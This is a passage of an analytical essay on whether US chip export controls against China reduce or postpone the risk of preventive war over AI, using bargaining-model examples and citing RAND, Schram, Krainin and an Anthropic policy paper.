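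In the bargaining models, only one of two states can be declining at a time, because their chances of winning a war against each other add up to 100 per cent. But both can believe they are declining. American officials may look at the gap between the two countries' AI models and fear being caught, while Chinese officials may look at the gap in chips and fear being left behind. To keep the peace, a settlement would then have to compensate both governments for the power they expect to lose, even though they cannot both lose it.

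### The case for a large and fast shift

The main argument for a fast shift is that AI could speed up its own development. AI coding agents are already crucial to building new AI systems. If AI came to do most of the research as well, each generation of systems could produce a better one sooner, and could also improve how chips are designed and made. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues argue that superintelligence could then arise very quickly and give one state a decisive advantage over its rivals.

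In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. The survey is better evidence of what AI researchers expect from AI than of how quickly armed forces could use the resulting technology.

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, gives a military example. Submarines deter a nuclear attack because they are hard to find, and the United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Suppose that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as before. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress. Before the last of the twelve submarines was first deployed, the science of finding submarines would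 be fifty years beyond the level otherwise expected when that submarine retires. The paper offers this as an illustration and does not predict when such a change might come.

Cyber weapons could shift power faster, since a state can use new software without waiting for new ships or missiles. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI could threaten the systems leaders use to command their forces, and that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a secret cyberattack had already compromised its systems. In 2025 RAND's Jim Mitre told the Senate Armed Services Committee that AGI might bring "the sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon", as The Washington Times (2025) reported.

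If progress were this fast, a rising state might have too little time to compensate its rival. In the earlier example, war could become the rival's better option if its chance of winning fell by just over 4 percentage points in a year, but none of these forecasts includes an estimate of how much AGI would change that chance.

### Nuclear deterrence

James Fearon, whose 1995 model the earlier example used, does not expect AGI to make a great-power war winnable. In his chapter for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI would not give a state a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a first strike, or a perfect defence against the surviving weapons. The attacker could never rehearse such a complex operation under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from outside networks or find other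 ways to deliver a bomb. A state that gained a huge economic and conventional military lead from AGI still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon worries more that AGI would help small groups make weapons of mass destruction.

Nuclear weapons make war more damaging, and they also reduce what a state loses when its odds of winning fall. In the earlier example, a declining state that would lose 7 in a war can gain nothing by threatening war in either year, so a fall in its odds from 0.70 to 0.50 does not weaken its bargaining position.

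This protection lasts only while both states can retaliate. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues fear that AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or enable missile defences to stop every incoming missile. A state with these abilities could threaten war while risking little itself, which would shift power far more than a change in the odds of winning a conventional war. Two guests Luisa Rodriguez interviewed think AI could improve targeting but doubt that an attacker could approach the near-total certainty it would need. They think cyberattacks are perhaps the most plausible way to prevent retaliation. The networks that connect leaders to their weapons are easier to reach than a command bunker 700 metres underground, which may be safe from missiles.

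Fearon's argument is strongest against a deliberate first strike, because the attacker would have to be confident of success. A state that feared such a strike would need much less confidence to act. Rendall and colleagues note that even unjustified fears of one could make states quick to fire in a crisis.

### Slow adoption and short-lived leads

A new capability changes the balance of power only once a state uses it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit the pace of social transformation more than progress in AI capabilities will. They still consider advanced AI transformative, and they want evidence on whether AI systems will be able to improve themselves. Their article announces a new research organisation and its starting theses, so it states a position more than it tests one.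 It builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, made a similar argument to Pruet and colleagues. He said AI's effect on armed forces would depend mainly on how well they assimilated it, and compared an unprepared military to someone who sits before a feast with his jaw wired shut. Stokes also writes in the CNAS study that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. The state that had it would need to apply it to valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and this might sometimes be unworkable.

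Slow adoption would weaken the motive for preventive war, since a slower shift leaves more time for concessions. Clark reports that Burdette and Demelash also expect less danger if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because states would be less afraid of a permanent disadvantage. The argument is weaker for cyber weapons, which a small specialist unit could use before the rest of the military had changed, and for AI research, where the companies that build the systems are also their first users.

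A fast shift might also be brief. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. A state that can copy a rival's breakthrough within a year gains little by going to war to stop it. Participants in a RAND exercise, *Infinite Potential*, considered how the United States might respond if China reached AGI first. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI gave a lasting first-mover advantage.

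### Whether an attack would work

A state that feared a rival's AI could attack its data centres or try to disable them with cyberattacks. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something ostensibly harmless. But they think either might risk nuclear war to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They think this is especially likely if the rival's AI were plainly undergoing an intelligence explosion. They also warn that an AI race would make war over Taiwan more likely, because much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from there.

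Some American analysts already discuss attacks as a policy option. Stokes recommends a scenario exercise in which officials would work out what might lead the United States to act against a Chinese AGI project and how it would do so. His options include diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres. The French news report *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama* notes that he calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project On Government Oversight, said it would be extremely reckless to strike data centres over how China might one day use them, according to 华侨网.

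Whether an attack is worthwhile depends on both the cost of war and the chance of stopping the rival's AI programme, as the earlier numbers can show. Suppose that, from next year on, the rival's AGI would deprive the declining state of everything in dispute and of the ability to refuse any other demand. Suppose the state values that ability at 5, half the value of everything in dispute. If it waits, it gets at most 1 this year and then loses the ability, a loss of 4.5 in today's terms, so peace is worth at most −3.5. If it attacks, its 0.70 chance of winning the disputed benefit is worth 7, minus the cost of war, but it still loses the ability if the attack fails to stop the programme. Attacking is better than waiting if the chance of stopping the programme is greater than (c − 6)/4.5, where c is the cost of war.

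| Cost of war to the declining state (c) | An attack pays if the chance of stopping the programme is above |
|---|---|
| 7 | 22% |
| 8 | 44% |
| 9 | 67% |
| 10 | 89% |
| 11 | An attack never pays |

A cost of 7 was high enough to prevent war without the further loss, but once that loss is included, a state can do better by attacking at that cost even if the attack will probably fail. A nuclear exchange would presumably cost far more than 11, a figure only slightly above the value of everything in dispute. But leaders who expected their country to lose its independence might also put the further loss far above 5.

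A state can make itself a less tempting target. Burdette and Demelash suggest spreading AI development across dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, which would make an attack less likely to succeed and demand more of the attacker. The option of covert action makes attacking more tempting. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Karl Mueller of RAND notes that the victim might be unable to identify who was behind a cyberattack, sabotage or an assassination, which makes it harder to deter these attacks by threatening retaliation. They might also demand much less of the attacker than a war would, though they might achieve less.

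### Leaders' beliefs about AGI

The decision to attack depends on what leaders expect, because no one can observe next year's balance of power. Mueller points out that even if AGI could never make a disarming first strike possible, a state might take preventive action because it feared a rival was about to gain that ability. A war over AGI could start, as the Iraq war did in 2003, from fear of a capability that did not exist.

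Leaders who are unsure whether the further loss will occur can still use the table above. They multiply the probability of the loss by the chance that an attack would prevent it, and attacking is worthwhile if the product exceeds the figure in the table. Their decision can therefore depend on how likely they think the loss is, even when the technology and the rival's plans are the same. At a cost of 7, leaders who put the probability of the loss at 20 per cent would not attack even if they were sure of success, while those who put it at 60 per cent would attack once the chance of success exceeded about 37 per cent.

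It is hard to tell what leaders believe now. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while it remains theoretical, which lowers the risk of preventive war. They also quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", though the slogan is weak evidence that he expects AGI to bring military dominance. One national security expert told Pruet and colleagues that leaders had enough information about AI but lacked a "visceral" belief in it. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, told the interviewers that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it cannot add four-digit numbers.

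RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary of a paper on preventive action, suggests that this kind of uncertainty might make the pressure to act especially strong, or might discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger they cannot measure. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) see a serious danger in an all-out race driven by the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They propose making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, so that the United States could withstand a bad outcome without having to win the race or slow it down.

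Clark concludes from Burdette and Demelash's work that telling policymakers how powerful AI may become could make a preventive attack more likely, but that keeping them ignorant is hard to defend. Sarah Kreps sees more danger in a long period of ambiguity before AGI, when states might misjudge each other's capabilities and intentions. She argues that a faster and more transparent race could stabilize relations by giving rivals consistent expectations. But if both rivals expected the first state to reach AGI to gain a lasting military advantage, Burdette and Demelash's analysis implies that the risk of attack would rise.

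## How economic denial can take the place of an attack

A state that fears a rival's growth can try to slow it by withholding something the rival needs. In the bargaining models, the declining state attacks when it would lose more by waiting a year than the rising state can compensate it for in that year. If denial reduces that loss enough, the bargaining range reopens.

### Spreading the fall over five years

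In the earlier invented example, the declining state's chance of winning fell from 0.70 to 0.50 in one year. War was worth 6 to it and the best peace only 4.6, so it attacked. Now suppose it can slow the fall by withholding some input from its rival, so that its chance of winning drops by four percentage points a year for five years. Assume for now that withholding the input costs it nothing. Everything else stays the same, so d is 0.9, war costs the declining state 1, and the rising state makes all the offers.

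War in the first year is still worth 6 to the declining state. But next year it will have a 0.66 chance of winning, so war will then be worth 5.6, or 5.04 in today's terms. If the rising state also hands over all of this year's benefit, peace is worth 6.04, slightly more than war, so the declining state has no reason to attack.

| Year | Chance of winning | Value of war now | Best credible peace | Share of the year's benefit needed to prevent war |
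|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 6.0 | 6.04 | 96% |
| 2 | 0.66 | 5.6 | 5.68 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.62 | 5.2 | 5.32 | 88% |
| 4 | 0.58 | 4.8 | 4.96 | 84% |
| 5 | 0.54 | 4.4 | 4.60 | 80% |
| 6 onwards | 0.50 | 4.0 | 4.60 | 40% |

Peace also holds in every later year, by a growing margin, because a state with worse odds expects less from a war and settles for less. The rising state ends up with 4, compared with 2 if it grew quickly and was attacked. It would get at least 5.4 if it could grow quickly without being attacked, so it has no reason to welcome denial.

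The last column shows the share of the disputed goods that the rising state must give up to keep this peace, which is 96 per cent in the first year. If it offered only 70 per cent, in line with the declining state's odds of winning a war, peace would be worth 5.74 to the declining state, which would still attack. Denial makes a bargain possible, but the rising state has to offer it, and a government that has just lost access to a vital import may be unwilling to.

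The order of the steps also matters. Four equal yearly falls of five points would fail, because peace in the first year would be worth only 5.95. Falls of 4.4, 4.9, 5.4 and 5.3 points would succeed, because the declining state can tolerate larger losses once its odds are lower. Denial should therefore be strictest at the start. American officials instead widened their chip controls in 2023 and again in 2024.

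Denial on the five-year schedule changes the outcome only if the declining state's losses from war would be between 0.6 and 6. Below 0.6, the state attacks even over a fall of four points. At 6 or above, it would not have attacked even over the sudden fall, so denial prevents nothing. A full-scale war between nuclear powers probably falls in this upper range. The argument applies better to limited strikes, or to leaders who believe they can keep a war limited.

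### Sanctions as a way of slowing a power shift

McCormack and Pascoe (2017), in *Sanctions and Preventive War*, use a formal model to show that a state can use sanctions to smooth a power shift that would otherwise lead to preventive war. The purpose of these sanctions is military containment, so they succeed if they preserve the existing balance for longer, even if they win no concession.

*Sanctions as a Tool for Peace*, Peace Science Digest's summary of the article for general readers, describes the model. One country decides whether to impose sanctions, and the two countries then either agree on terms or fight. Sanctions reduce consumption in both countries and shift military power towards the country that imposes them. The strength of these effects depends on how much the two economies rely on each other.

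In the model, moderate sanctions make war much less likely, but sanctions that are too weak or too severe can make it more likely. Weak sanctions impose economic costs on both countries while barely changing the military balance. Severe ones may lead the target to rush to arm, or to attack before the sanctions take effect.

The running example, which is not McCormack and Pascoe's, can show how a weak measure might make war more attractive than peace. Suppose the declining state's odds were going to fall by only four points this year, so peace was worth 6.04 and would have held. If the state then imposes a sanction that costs it 0.1 and reduces the fall to 3.5 points, peace is worth about 5.99, slightly less than war. A well-informed government would never impose such a sanction, and would lift it if it discovered the mistake. But governments misjudge the effect of sanctions, and Kim's work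 on economic containment suggests that measures of this kind are hard to remove.

One of McCormack and Pascoe's two cases is the American sanctions on Iran during its war with Iraq in the 1980s. Iran's defence budget and armed forces had been growing quickly, but its equipment was largely Western and needed Western parts. According to Peace Science Digest, Iran had to use poor substitutes, and only 12 of its original 500 helicopters could still fly at the end of the war. It received 184 of the 1,500 tanks it had ordered before the war.

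These figures show that a supplier can cripple an army that depends on it. They are weaker evidence that sanctions took the place of an American attack, since that could only have happened if Washington had been close to attacking. Iran's long war against Iraq also presumably destroyed many of the helicopters.

The comparison with chips is also imperfect, because a helicopter without spare parts soon stops flying, whereas an AI chip already in a data centre keeps working. Withholding chips therefore mostly limits how much computing power a rival can add. Chipmaking machines are closer to the Iranian helicopters because they need regular servicing, which is one reason supporters of tighter controls want to restrict maintenance as well as sales.

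McCormack and Pascoe also argue for comparing the result of sanctions with what would have happened without them, not with the situation beforehand. A state that expects to decline may impose sanctions, decline anyway and still have gained from them. By this standard, the improvement in Chinese AI since 2022 does not show that chip denial has failed. The standard is correct, but it makes the claim of success hard to refute, because supporters can credit the controls with any year in which no war occurs, and nobody can observe what would have happened that year without them.

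Using sanctions to slow a power shift also conflicts with the usual practice of using them to bargain. The peace researcher David Cortright, quoted in the digest, holds that sanctions work when the sender offers to lift them in return for a settlement. A state trying to slow a power shift cannot make that offer so easily, because lifting the sanctions would let the rival grow faster again. It has to offer something else or accept that the target has little reason to cooperate.

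### Limited operations short of war

Force can also slow a rival. In *Hassling*, Schram (2021) studies low-level military operations that weaken a rising state without defeating it. He shows that these operations can prevent a larger war, although many scholars and officials consider them dangerous because a mistake could turn them into one. When the rising state's growth has ruled out a peaceful bargain, weakening it can make one possible again, and both states may be better off than after a full preventive war.

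His three cases are Israel's bombing of a Syrian reactor in 2007, American operations in Iraq from 1991 to 2003, and Russian operations in Ukraine from 2014. The Israeli case fits the argument best. Israeli leaders had learned in 2006 that Syria was building the reactor and considered a nuclear-armed Syria a threat to Israel's existence. They disabled Syria's air defences electronically, bombed the site and stopped there. The other two cases ended in the invasions of 2003 and 2022, which the limited operations had at most delayed.

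In *Uncertainty in Crisis Bargaining with Multiple Policy Options*, Kenkel and Schram (2023) extend the term "hassling" to any costly coercion short of war, including sanctions, so it covers chip denial. They count the Israeli air raid on Syria as hassling because it did not permanently prevent Syria from getting a nuclear weapon, and the 2003 invasion of Iraq as war because it removed the government. In Schram's terms, then, an American strike on a Chinese data centre would be an alternative to preventive war, though Levy would call the strike itself preventive.

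When a state has options between peace and war, a rival can no longer infer from its military strength how likely it is to fight. In one of Kenkel and Schram's examples, a weaker defender would get 0.10 from war and 0.05 from hassling, a milder option, so it goes to war. A stronger defender would get 0.20 from war but 0.30 from hassling, so it hassles. If neither could hassle, both would fight. The result is different if states that are stronger in war are less able to hassle, and Kenkel and Schram treat the link between the two abilities as an empirical question in each case.

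American power over the chip supply comes from the position of American companies and their allies in an industry that China cannot yet replace, not from the armed forces. The United States could therefore lose its best alternative to an attack without becoming weaker militarily. It would then be more like the defender in the first example, which fought because its other option was poor.

### When a better alternative backfires

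An effective alternative to war can also encourage the behaviour it is meant to stop. In *When Deterrence Fails* (Schram, 2020), a rising state decides how much to invest in its future military power. Its rival sees the investment and can accept it, hassle or go to war. The rising state does not fully know how well its rival can hassle, so it does not know exactly how much investment would provoke war.

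In the model, hassling reduces the rival's payoff by h²/F, where h is the reduction in the rising state's chance of winning and F is the rival's skill at hassling. The rival prefers war if the rising state's investment exceeds the two states' combined costs of war plus F/4. Greater skill raises this limit because the rival loses less when it responds to a larger investment by hassling.

Schram gives an example in which the rising state thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its rival is skilled at hassling and a 20 per cent chance that it is less skilled. At first, the most the rising state can invest without provoking war is 0.675 against the skilled rival and 0.625 against the less skilled one. It invests 0.625, which is safe against both, because investing slightly more is not worth a 20 per cent chance of war. The rival's abilities then visibly improve, and the limits rise to 0.825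 and 0.65. The rising state now has much more to gain by taking the risk, so it invests 0.825, and the chance of war rises from zero to 20 per cent. The skilled rival's payoff falls from 0.45 to 0.40, while the less skilled rival's stays at 0.40.

The damage can occur without war. If a visible improvement makes skilled and less skilled rivals behave more alike, the rising state can judge the limit more accurately and invest almost up to it. The rival then has to hassle more and loses the advantage of being hard to read.

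Both effects occur only if the rising state sees the improvement. In the model, a hidden improvement never leaves the rival worse off, although Schram warns that secrets can leak. A visible improvement doesn't backfire if it also raises what the rival would get from war, because the threat of war then grows along with the milder option.

Schram applies the model to Saddam Hussein, who turned away weapons inspectors after the United States had bombed Iraqi weapons sites for four days in 1998. After his capture, Saddam told an FBI interviewer that Iraq could have absorbed another such strike, and that he had worried more about revealing Iraq's weaknesses to Iran. In recordings of his earlier meetings, an adviser predicts that the Americans would use air strikes and not send troops. On this reading, Saddam was willing to defy the United States because it was good at limited bombing, and he expected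 it to respond with strikes that Iraq could survive. This complements Debs and Monteiro's account, which explains why Washington could not tell whether Iraq was arming but gives less explanation of why Saddam ran the risk.

Chip denial is highly visible because the Commerce Department has to publish its rules. If Chinese leaders are confident that Washington will answer each advance with another export rule rather than an attack, they have less to fear from pressing ahead. Two things limit this danger. Chinese companies build AI largely for commercial reasons, so the threat of war may not have been restraining them much. If the controls already leave China's armed forces with less compute, they also improve American prospects in a war, which in Schram's model is enough to prevent the policy from backfiring.

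### Trade barriers that make winning less valuable

Trade barriers can also keep the peace without slowing anyone's growth, by shrinking what the winner of a war would get. The declining state's odds of winning may fall just as far and as fast as before, but it has less reason to fight over a smaller prize.

In the example of the sudden fall from 0.70 to 0.50, the disputed benefit could be a shared market. Barriers reduce its value to 0.75 this year. If the states keep the peace, they remove the barriers next year and the market is worth 1 a year from then on. If they fight, the barriers stay and the winner gets only 0.75 a year. War is now worth 0.70 × 7.5 − 1 = 4.25 to the declining state, while the best peace is worth 0.75 + 3.6 = 4.35, so it does not attack. With these odds and costs, the barriers have to destroy at least 23 per cent of the market's value to prevent war.

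The rising state has a reason to leave such barriers in place for a while, even though they make the market poorer. Its payoff is 5.5 if it keeps them and buys off its rival, but 2 if it removes them and has to fight.

The result depends on peace leading to free trade and war preventing it. If the barriers stayed in place either way, they would reduce the rewards of peace as well as those of war, and the declining state would prefer peace only if they destroyed five sixths of the market's value.

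Trade between the United States and China loosely illustrates this, with a trade war in place of a military one. Before China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, high trade barriers limited what either country could gain from an economic fight. Afterwards the barriers fell, trade grew enormously, and in 2018 the United States began a trade war. But China's economic power also grew quickly in those years, and a large, fast power shift could have caused the trade war by itself, so the sequence of events doesn't show which explanation is right.

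This mechanism gives little support to chip denial. The controls reduce trade, but an American government considering an attack on a Chinese AI programme would be trying to avoid a future loss of power, and would hardly be fighting for a share of the chip market. If chip denial keeps the peace, it must do so mainly by slowing the change in each side's odds of winning a war.

### The argument for a commanding lead

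Some supporters of chip denial want a large lead over China as well as a slower Chinese advance. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American developer of the Claude models, argues that the United States and its allies should secure a lead of 12 to 24 months in the most capable AI. It puts the present lead at several months or more. To widen it, Anthropic wants the government to stop chip smuggling, keep Chinese developers from using foreign data centres, tighten the rules on chipmaking machines and act against distillation, in which one developer trains its model on the outputs of another's.

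The paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States is far ahead in AI, and its advantage is "a powerful deterrent to aggression". In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China uses them so widely in its economy and armed forces that the balance of power shifts in its favour. Anthropic calls a close race destabilising and expects it to push companies to release models without enough safety testing. It also thinks talks with China on AI safety would go better from a position of strength.

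Anthropic would gain commercially from the policies it recommends, because distillation takes value from products like its own and, in its preferred scenario, Chinese companies win customers only in a narrow group of autocracies. That interest does not make the argument wrong. But the scenarios are illustrations, and in them Anthropic assumes, without testing, that a large lead would deter aggression in 2028.

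The bargaining models support part of the claim. Suppose two states are competing over something worth 10, the leader has a 0.90 chance of winning a war, and the rival would suffer losses of 1 by fighting. War is then worth 0.10 × 10 − 1 = 0 to the rival, so it has nothing to gain by attacking, however badly it expects to do later. If the lead is steady, the leader has no reason to attack either. Anthropic describes the competition as a continuing contest without a finish line. If that is right, a constant lead of a year or two might produce no power shift.

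A steady close race would not lead to an attack either. In the models, the motive to attack depends on how fast the odds of winning are changing, and a state with a large lead tolerates less change. In the running example, a state with a 0.50 chance of winning can tolerate a fall of up to 6.7 percentage points in a year without attacking. At 0.70 it can tolerate 4.4 points, and at 0.90 only 2.2. The more a state expects to win by fighting now, the harder it is for a rival to match that by offering concessions. This agrees with Burdette and Demelash's judgment that a state is more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

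Levy, by contrast, holds that a state with an enormous advantage has little reason to hurry. This applies best when the rival is so far behind that it cannot close much of the gap for years. With AI, the gap may close sooner. Anthropic itself expects that a government could put a new capability into military use within weeks of a model acquiring it. If so, a rival that reached that capability two years late would still gain its military benefits quickly, and denial would have delayed a sudden shift in power without making it gradual.

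Widening the American lead also shifts power, against China. If the American chance of winning rose from 0.70 to 0.90, China's would fall from 0.30 to 0.10. China would gain nothing by attacking once its chance had fallen to 0.10, but before then it might see a last chance to fight on tolerable terms. With the same costs and with the United States making the offers, China has this motive if its chance of winning falls by more than about nine percentage points in a year.

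### What denial may cost and how exact it has to be

The example so far has left out the harm that denial does to the denying state, which loses export earnings and risks retaliation. These losses make peace less attractive to that state, and the rising state cannot make up for them if it is already handing over almost everything in dispute.

In the five-year example, the margin in the first year is 0.04, so denial can take the place of an attack only if it costs the declining state no more than 4 per cent of one year's disputed benefit. The limit rises to 0.22 if denial slows the fall in the odds to two points a year, and to 0.40 if it stops the fall completely. In the five-year case, denial improves the state's prospects for next year by 1.44 in today's terms, so if the state has already decided not to fight, denial is worth any price below that. But if the price is above 0.04, the state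 would do even better to attack. Chip denial can therefore be worth the money to a government without removing its own motive for war.

These limits would be looser if the denying state could count on a share of what both sides save by not fighting, as in Powell's stricter test for war. They are also looser when war costs the declining state more. At odds of 0.70, it could tolerate a first-year fall of 6.7 points if war cost it 3, and 8.9 points if war cost it 5.

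With the original costs, denial that costs nothing to impose must keep the yearly change in the American chance of winning a war between a fall of 4.4 percentage points and a rise of about 9. A larger fall would tempt the United States to attack, and a larger rise would tempt China. Officials can influence these odds only indirectly, by limiting chip performance and deciding on licence applications. Nobody can reliably predict how much a given amount of compute would change the odds, and the effect could jump if some quantity of compute carried China across a threshold.

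Officials also have not adjusted the controls according to any such estimate. The January 2026 rule ties the volume of sales it permits partly to what American customers buy. A government trying to keep a power shift within safe limits would tie that volume to some measure of China's military gains.

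## Whether slowing the shift removes the danger or postpones it

In the five-year example, denial lasted for the whole power shift. Real controls may not last that long. The denying government can lift them, the denied state can find other suppliers, and better algorithms can get the same results from fewer chips.

Chip denial could slow the rival permanently, or it could hold the balance of power nearly still for some years and then end. It could also weaken gradually, or delay the shift until the shift no longer matters. The denying state's motive for attack disappears in the last case, and it returns if a freeze ends too early. With a permanent slowdown or a gradual weakening, whether the motive remains depends on how much of the shift is still to come, how fast it comes and how patient the leaders are.

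### When a freeze ends

Suppose the controls hold for one year, and the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.70 to 0.66. The controls then collapse, and its chance falls to 0.50 over the following year. As before, d is 0.9, war costs each state 1, and the rising state makes all the offers.

The declining state waits in the first year, because waiting is worth up to 6.04 to it and war is worth 6. It attacks in the second year, when war is worth 5.6 and the best credible peace is worth only 4.6. Peace is worth that little because the state's position will be worth 4 once its odds have fallen to 0.50.

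The rising state would accept this postponement. If it gives up 96 per cent of the first year's benefit and is attacked in the second year, its prospects are worth 2.2, compared with 2 if it is attacked at once. But it cannot use the extra year to secure a lasting peace, because the declining state will already have received any first-year concession when it decides what to do in the second year. Fighting a year later gains the two states 0.2 between them, whereas not fighting at all would have saved them 2.

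How long the controls hold therefore matters a great deal. In the table below, the odds fall by four points a year while the controls work and drop to 0.50 in the year after they fail.

| Full years the controls hold | Chance of winning when they fail | Value of war then | Best credible peace | Does the state attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 6.0 | 4.6 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.66 | 5.6 | 4.6 | Yes |
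| 2 | 0.62 | 5.2 | 4.6 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.58 | 4.8 | 4.6 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.54 | 4.4 | 4.6 | No |

Controls that last four years prevent the war, because the remaining fall is small enough for the rising state to compensate the declining state for it. Controls that last one, two or three years only postpone the war. These results depend on the rising state's strong bargaining position. If the declining state could count on getting about 56 per cent of the savings from avoiding war after the shift, it would not attack even if the controls failed after one year.

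The denying government can also choose to end a freeze. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds write that Washington could make deals with China over American technology controls or enforce them strictly, but they think a middle path is more likely. A president who trades the controls away presumably doesn't fear the resulting power shift enough to attack over it. The danger is greater if a later president does fear it and the chips have already been delivered.

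### Slow shifts that last a long time

A permanent slowdown keeps the fall from suddenly speeding up, but a relatively slow shift can still cause a preventive war if it goes on for long enough, as Krainin (2017) shows in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*. In his model, the shift can take any number of periods, and both states have complete information. He derives a sufficient condition for war that covers more cases than earlier models did. He also finds that war may come only after a delay, as in the example of the lapsed controls.

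Extending Powell's one-year test to many years shows how a slow shift can have this effect. As before, D(t) is what the declining state can get by fighting now, and B is the value of the whole benefit. R(t+n) is what the rising state will be able to get by fighting n years from now. No peace can last if, for any n:

D(t) > B − dⁿ × R(t+n)

The rising state will not accept less in year t+n than it could then win by fighting. So even if the rising state hands over everything until that year, the declining state can get no more than the right-hand side. When n is 1, this is Powell's test.

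Suppose the declining state's chance of winning starts at 0.90 and falls by eight points a year for ten years, to 0.10. War now is worth 8 to it. After ten years, war will be worth 8 to the rising state, or about 2.8 in today's terms. The most the declining state can get from peace is 10 − 2.8 = 7.2, so it prefers war, whoever makes the offers. Powell's one-year test would miss this problem because, at a starting chance of 0.90, it predicts certain war only if that chance falls by more than about 22 points in a single year.

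The two tests differ in what they assume the rising state will accept next year. The one-year test assumes it might settle for 0.8, which is what it could get by fighting. But a state that expects nine more years of growth has no reason to settle for so little, because continued peace would be worth 3.1 to it next year even if it took nothing until it reached full strength. The declining state knows this, so it will not believe a promise to accept less.

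In Fearon's version, where the rising state makes all the offers, comparing each year of the shift with the next is enough to find out when war will start. A government that checks only whether it is better off waiting this year, as in the first year of the lapse example, can miss a war it would have predicted by making the same comparison for next year.

How slow a shift must be for safety depends on how much leaders care about the future. Suppose war permanently destroys a tenth of the disputed benefit, as in Powell's version of the model, and the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.70 to 0.50. The table shows how quickly that chance must fall for the many-year test to rule out a lasting peace.

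| Value of next year's benefit compared with this year's (d) | No peace can last if the fall takes at most |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 year |
| 0.95 | 3 years |
| 0.98 | 9 years |
| 0.99 | 19 years |

Stretching the fall over five years is enough to pass this test for the least patient leaders in the table, but not for leaders who value next year's benefit at 98 per cent of this year's. For the most patient, even a fall of about one point a year leads to war if it continues for 19 years. If denial also cut the total fall to 11 points or less, a lasting peace would be possible however patient the leaders were. Controls that leave the rival permanently weaker than it would otherwise have been are therefore safer than controls that only delay its rise to the same strength.

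The results for very patient leaders are a poor guide to what a real government would do, because they depend on both states knowing the course of the shift 10 or 20 years in advance. No one can forecast the military balance between the United States and China in AI that far ahead, and an American president who faces an election within four years may well put less weight on the 2040s than the leaders in these models do. Krainin's result still weakens the claim that slowing China down must be safe because slow shifts are safe. It also connects the bargaining models with Organski's power transition theory, which is about long-term changes of this kind.

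### Controls that weaken while the rules stay the same

Controls can become less effective even if nobody changes or breaks them. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, sets out a framework for governments that want to keep dangerous AI capabilities from people or groups they do not trust. Once a developer has shown that a capability is possible, others can usually reproduce it more cheaply as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads.

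In the framework, each actor weighs the value of the capability against the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more actors want the capability, and their number further exceeds the number the authorities are willing to allow. The authorities must then restrain more and more actors, and may eventually be unable to sustain the effort. This failure is not inevitable, because policy can influence most of the conditions it requires. Export controls and rules on access to rented computing raise the cost of acquisition, which gives governments limited extra time. They can extend that time by investing in enforcement methods that do not become much more expensive as the number of actors grows.

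An invented example, not Sytsma's, shows why the delay is limited. Suppose an AI model with some military use costs $8 billion to build today, the cost halves every year, and a rival can spend $1 billion. Without controls, the rival can build the model in three years. Controls that double the rival's costs add one year, and controls that quadruple them add two. The rival still gets the model, and the denying state has to double the rival's costs again for each further year of delay.

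Sytsma considers many possible users, whereas chip denial mainly targets one large state. The growing number of actors therefore matters less here, although every new company that can supply or rent out chips gives American authorities another to watch. The falling cost of reproducing a capability matters as much here as it does in Sytsma's case.

The American lead need not disappear. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes between policies aimed at the most advanced models of the day and policies aimed at a fixed level of capability. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching any given level of performance falls quickly. A rival could therefore acquire every capability the leader has today and still be as far behind as it is now.

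Whether the size of the lead or the rival's own capabilities matter more for war depends on how AI affects the military balance. If the better model usually wins, as it might in a contest between cyberattack and cyberdefence, a constant lead keeps the odds constant, and the falling cost of older capabilities does little harm. If a particular capability is decisive, such as the ability to find submarines, the balance shifts when the rival acquires it, even if the leader has moved on to something better. Chip denial can only postpone this second kind of shift, unless the leader finds a defence in the meantime.

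Better algorithms also weaken rules that depend on counting chips. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, points out that algorithmic progress may force them to monitor smaller clusters of chips. They could also lose track of existing or new chips, or their monitoring could fail to withstand deliberate attempts to defeat it.

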